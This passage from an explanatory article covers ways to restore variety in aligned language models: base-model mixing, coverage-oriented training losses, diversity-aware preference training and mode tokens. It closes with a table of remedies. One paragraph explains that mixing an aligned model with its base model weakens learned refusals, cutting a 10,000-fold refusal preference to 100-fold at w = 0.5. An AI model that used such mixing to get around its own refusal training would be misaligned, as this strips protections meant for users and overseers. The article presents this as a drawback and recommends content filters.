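Quality depends on how much influence the base model gets. With a high threshold, BACo tends to cut answers short because one of the models produces the end-of-text marker too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these answers by their length and regenerating them. They also found that the base model contributes most near the beginning of a text. This suits stories but not long lists, which need as much variety in their last items as in their first.

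The most serious drawback is reduced safety. The mix weakens everything the model learned from reward training, including refusals. If reward training multiplied the odds of refusing a dangerous request by 10,000, a mix with w = 0.5 leaves a factor of only 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more diverse output could include more harmful output, and they recommend ordinary content filters. A user could also skip the mix and use only the aligned model for any request it refuses.

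### Changing the training

Training can make varied output the default, but only a model's developer or someone able to fine-tune an open model can do this. There is also less evidence for training than for the methods above.

Coverage-oriented losses change how much each word of the training text counts. Ordinary training gives every token the same weight. One of the losses that Verine and colleagues propose multiplies the weight by

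Q^(1 − α)

where Q is the probability the model currently gives the token. With α = 1 nothing changes. With α = 1.4, a token at 1% gets 6.3 times the ordinary weight and a token at 50% gets 1.3 times, so training concentrates on words that the model neglects. An existing method, GOLD, corresponds to α = 0.5 and has the opposite effect. On stories, it raised the precision of Olmo 1B to 99.3% but left a recall of only 0.2%.

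Greater coverage usually comes with lower precision. On stories, one of the new losses raised the recall of Llama 3.2 3B from 8.1% to 19.0% and lowered its precision from 77.4% to 59.9%. On short maths programs, the loss with α = 1.4 raised Olmo 1B's recall from 36.6% to 46.1%, while the share of programs correct on the first attempt fell from 42.0% to 30.1%. Verine and colleagues applied these losses during fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much of the added coverage would remain after preference training.

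Preference training can include variety among its goals. Suppose that eight of ten sampled metaphors use the river, one good one uses a thief, and one makes no sense. Ordinary comparisons mostly teach the model to prefer a polished river metaphor to the nonsensical one. A diversity-aware method can present the thief metaphor as better than a weak river metaphor, which makes a good but uncommon idea more likely. Wang and colleagues describe such methods as effective, but warn that changing the model's distribution can harm its safety and helpfulness. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) evaluates its approach on 100 NoveltyBench prompts, which at least tests for different answers and not just different words.

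Two recent methods train a model to produce variety on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses reinforcement learning with explicit mode tokens, which are extra inputs that select a way of answering. If ten such tokens each led to a different idea, a program could get varied answers by choosing one at random, even if the model were almost deterministic after each token. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control which of several correct modes the model samples. It reports that its method preserved variety during reinforcement learning on maths and code, whereas models that started from standard fine-tuning collapsed. Independent tests are still needed to show whether either method helps with stories or opinions.

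Broader fine-tuning data is the simplest change, but its effect may not last. In the Olmo 3 models, later training stages removed the variety that broader data had seemed to restore. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that DPO reduced variety the most in two earlier Olmo families. Developers should measure variety after every stage, because preference training can undo the gains from better fine-tuning data.

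### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The remedies in each row are for users who have already run the diagnostic batches and removed unacceptable answers.

| Diagnosis | Access to prompts only | Access to base weights | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ideas appear in a few percent of answers | Draw many answers and discard repeats | The same, or a mix with a small w to reduce the number of draws | Rarely worth the cost |
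| Wording varies but the idea does not | Ask for one long list, or show earlier answers | Use BACo or a mix for the premise, then the aligned model alone | Preference pairs that favour good but uncommon ideas |
| Answers are nearly fixed, but the base model gives many good ones | Show earlier answers, or try a smaller or different model | BACo or a mix, with a content filter | Broader data or a coverage-oriented loss, measured after every stage |
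| The base model is just as narrow | Put specific ideas or subjects in the prompt | Little to gain from this base model | Add examples that contain the missing ideas |
| Only the base model's bad answers were more varied | Keep the aligned model as it is | Avoid mixing, which would bring the errors back | No change needed |
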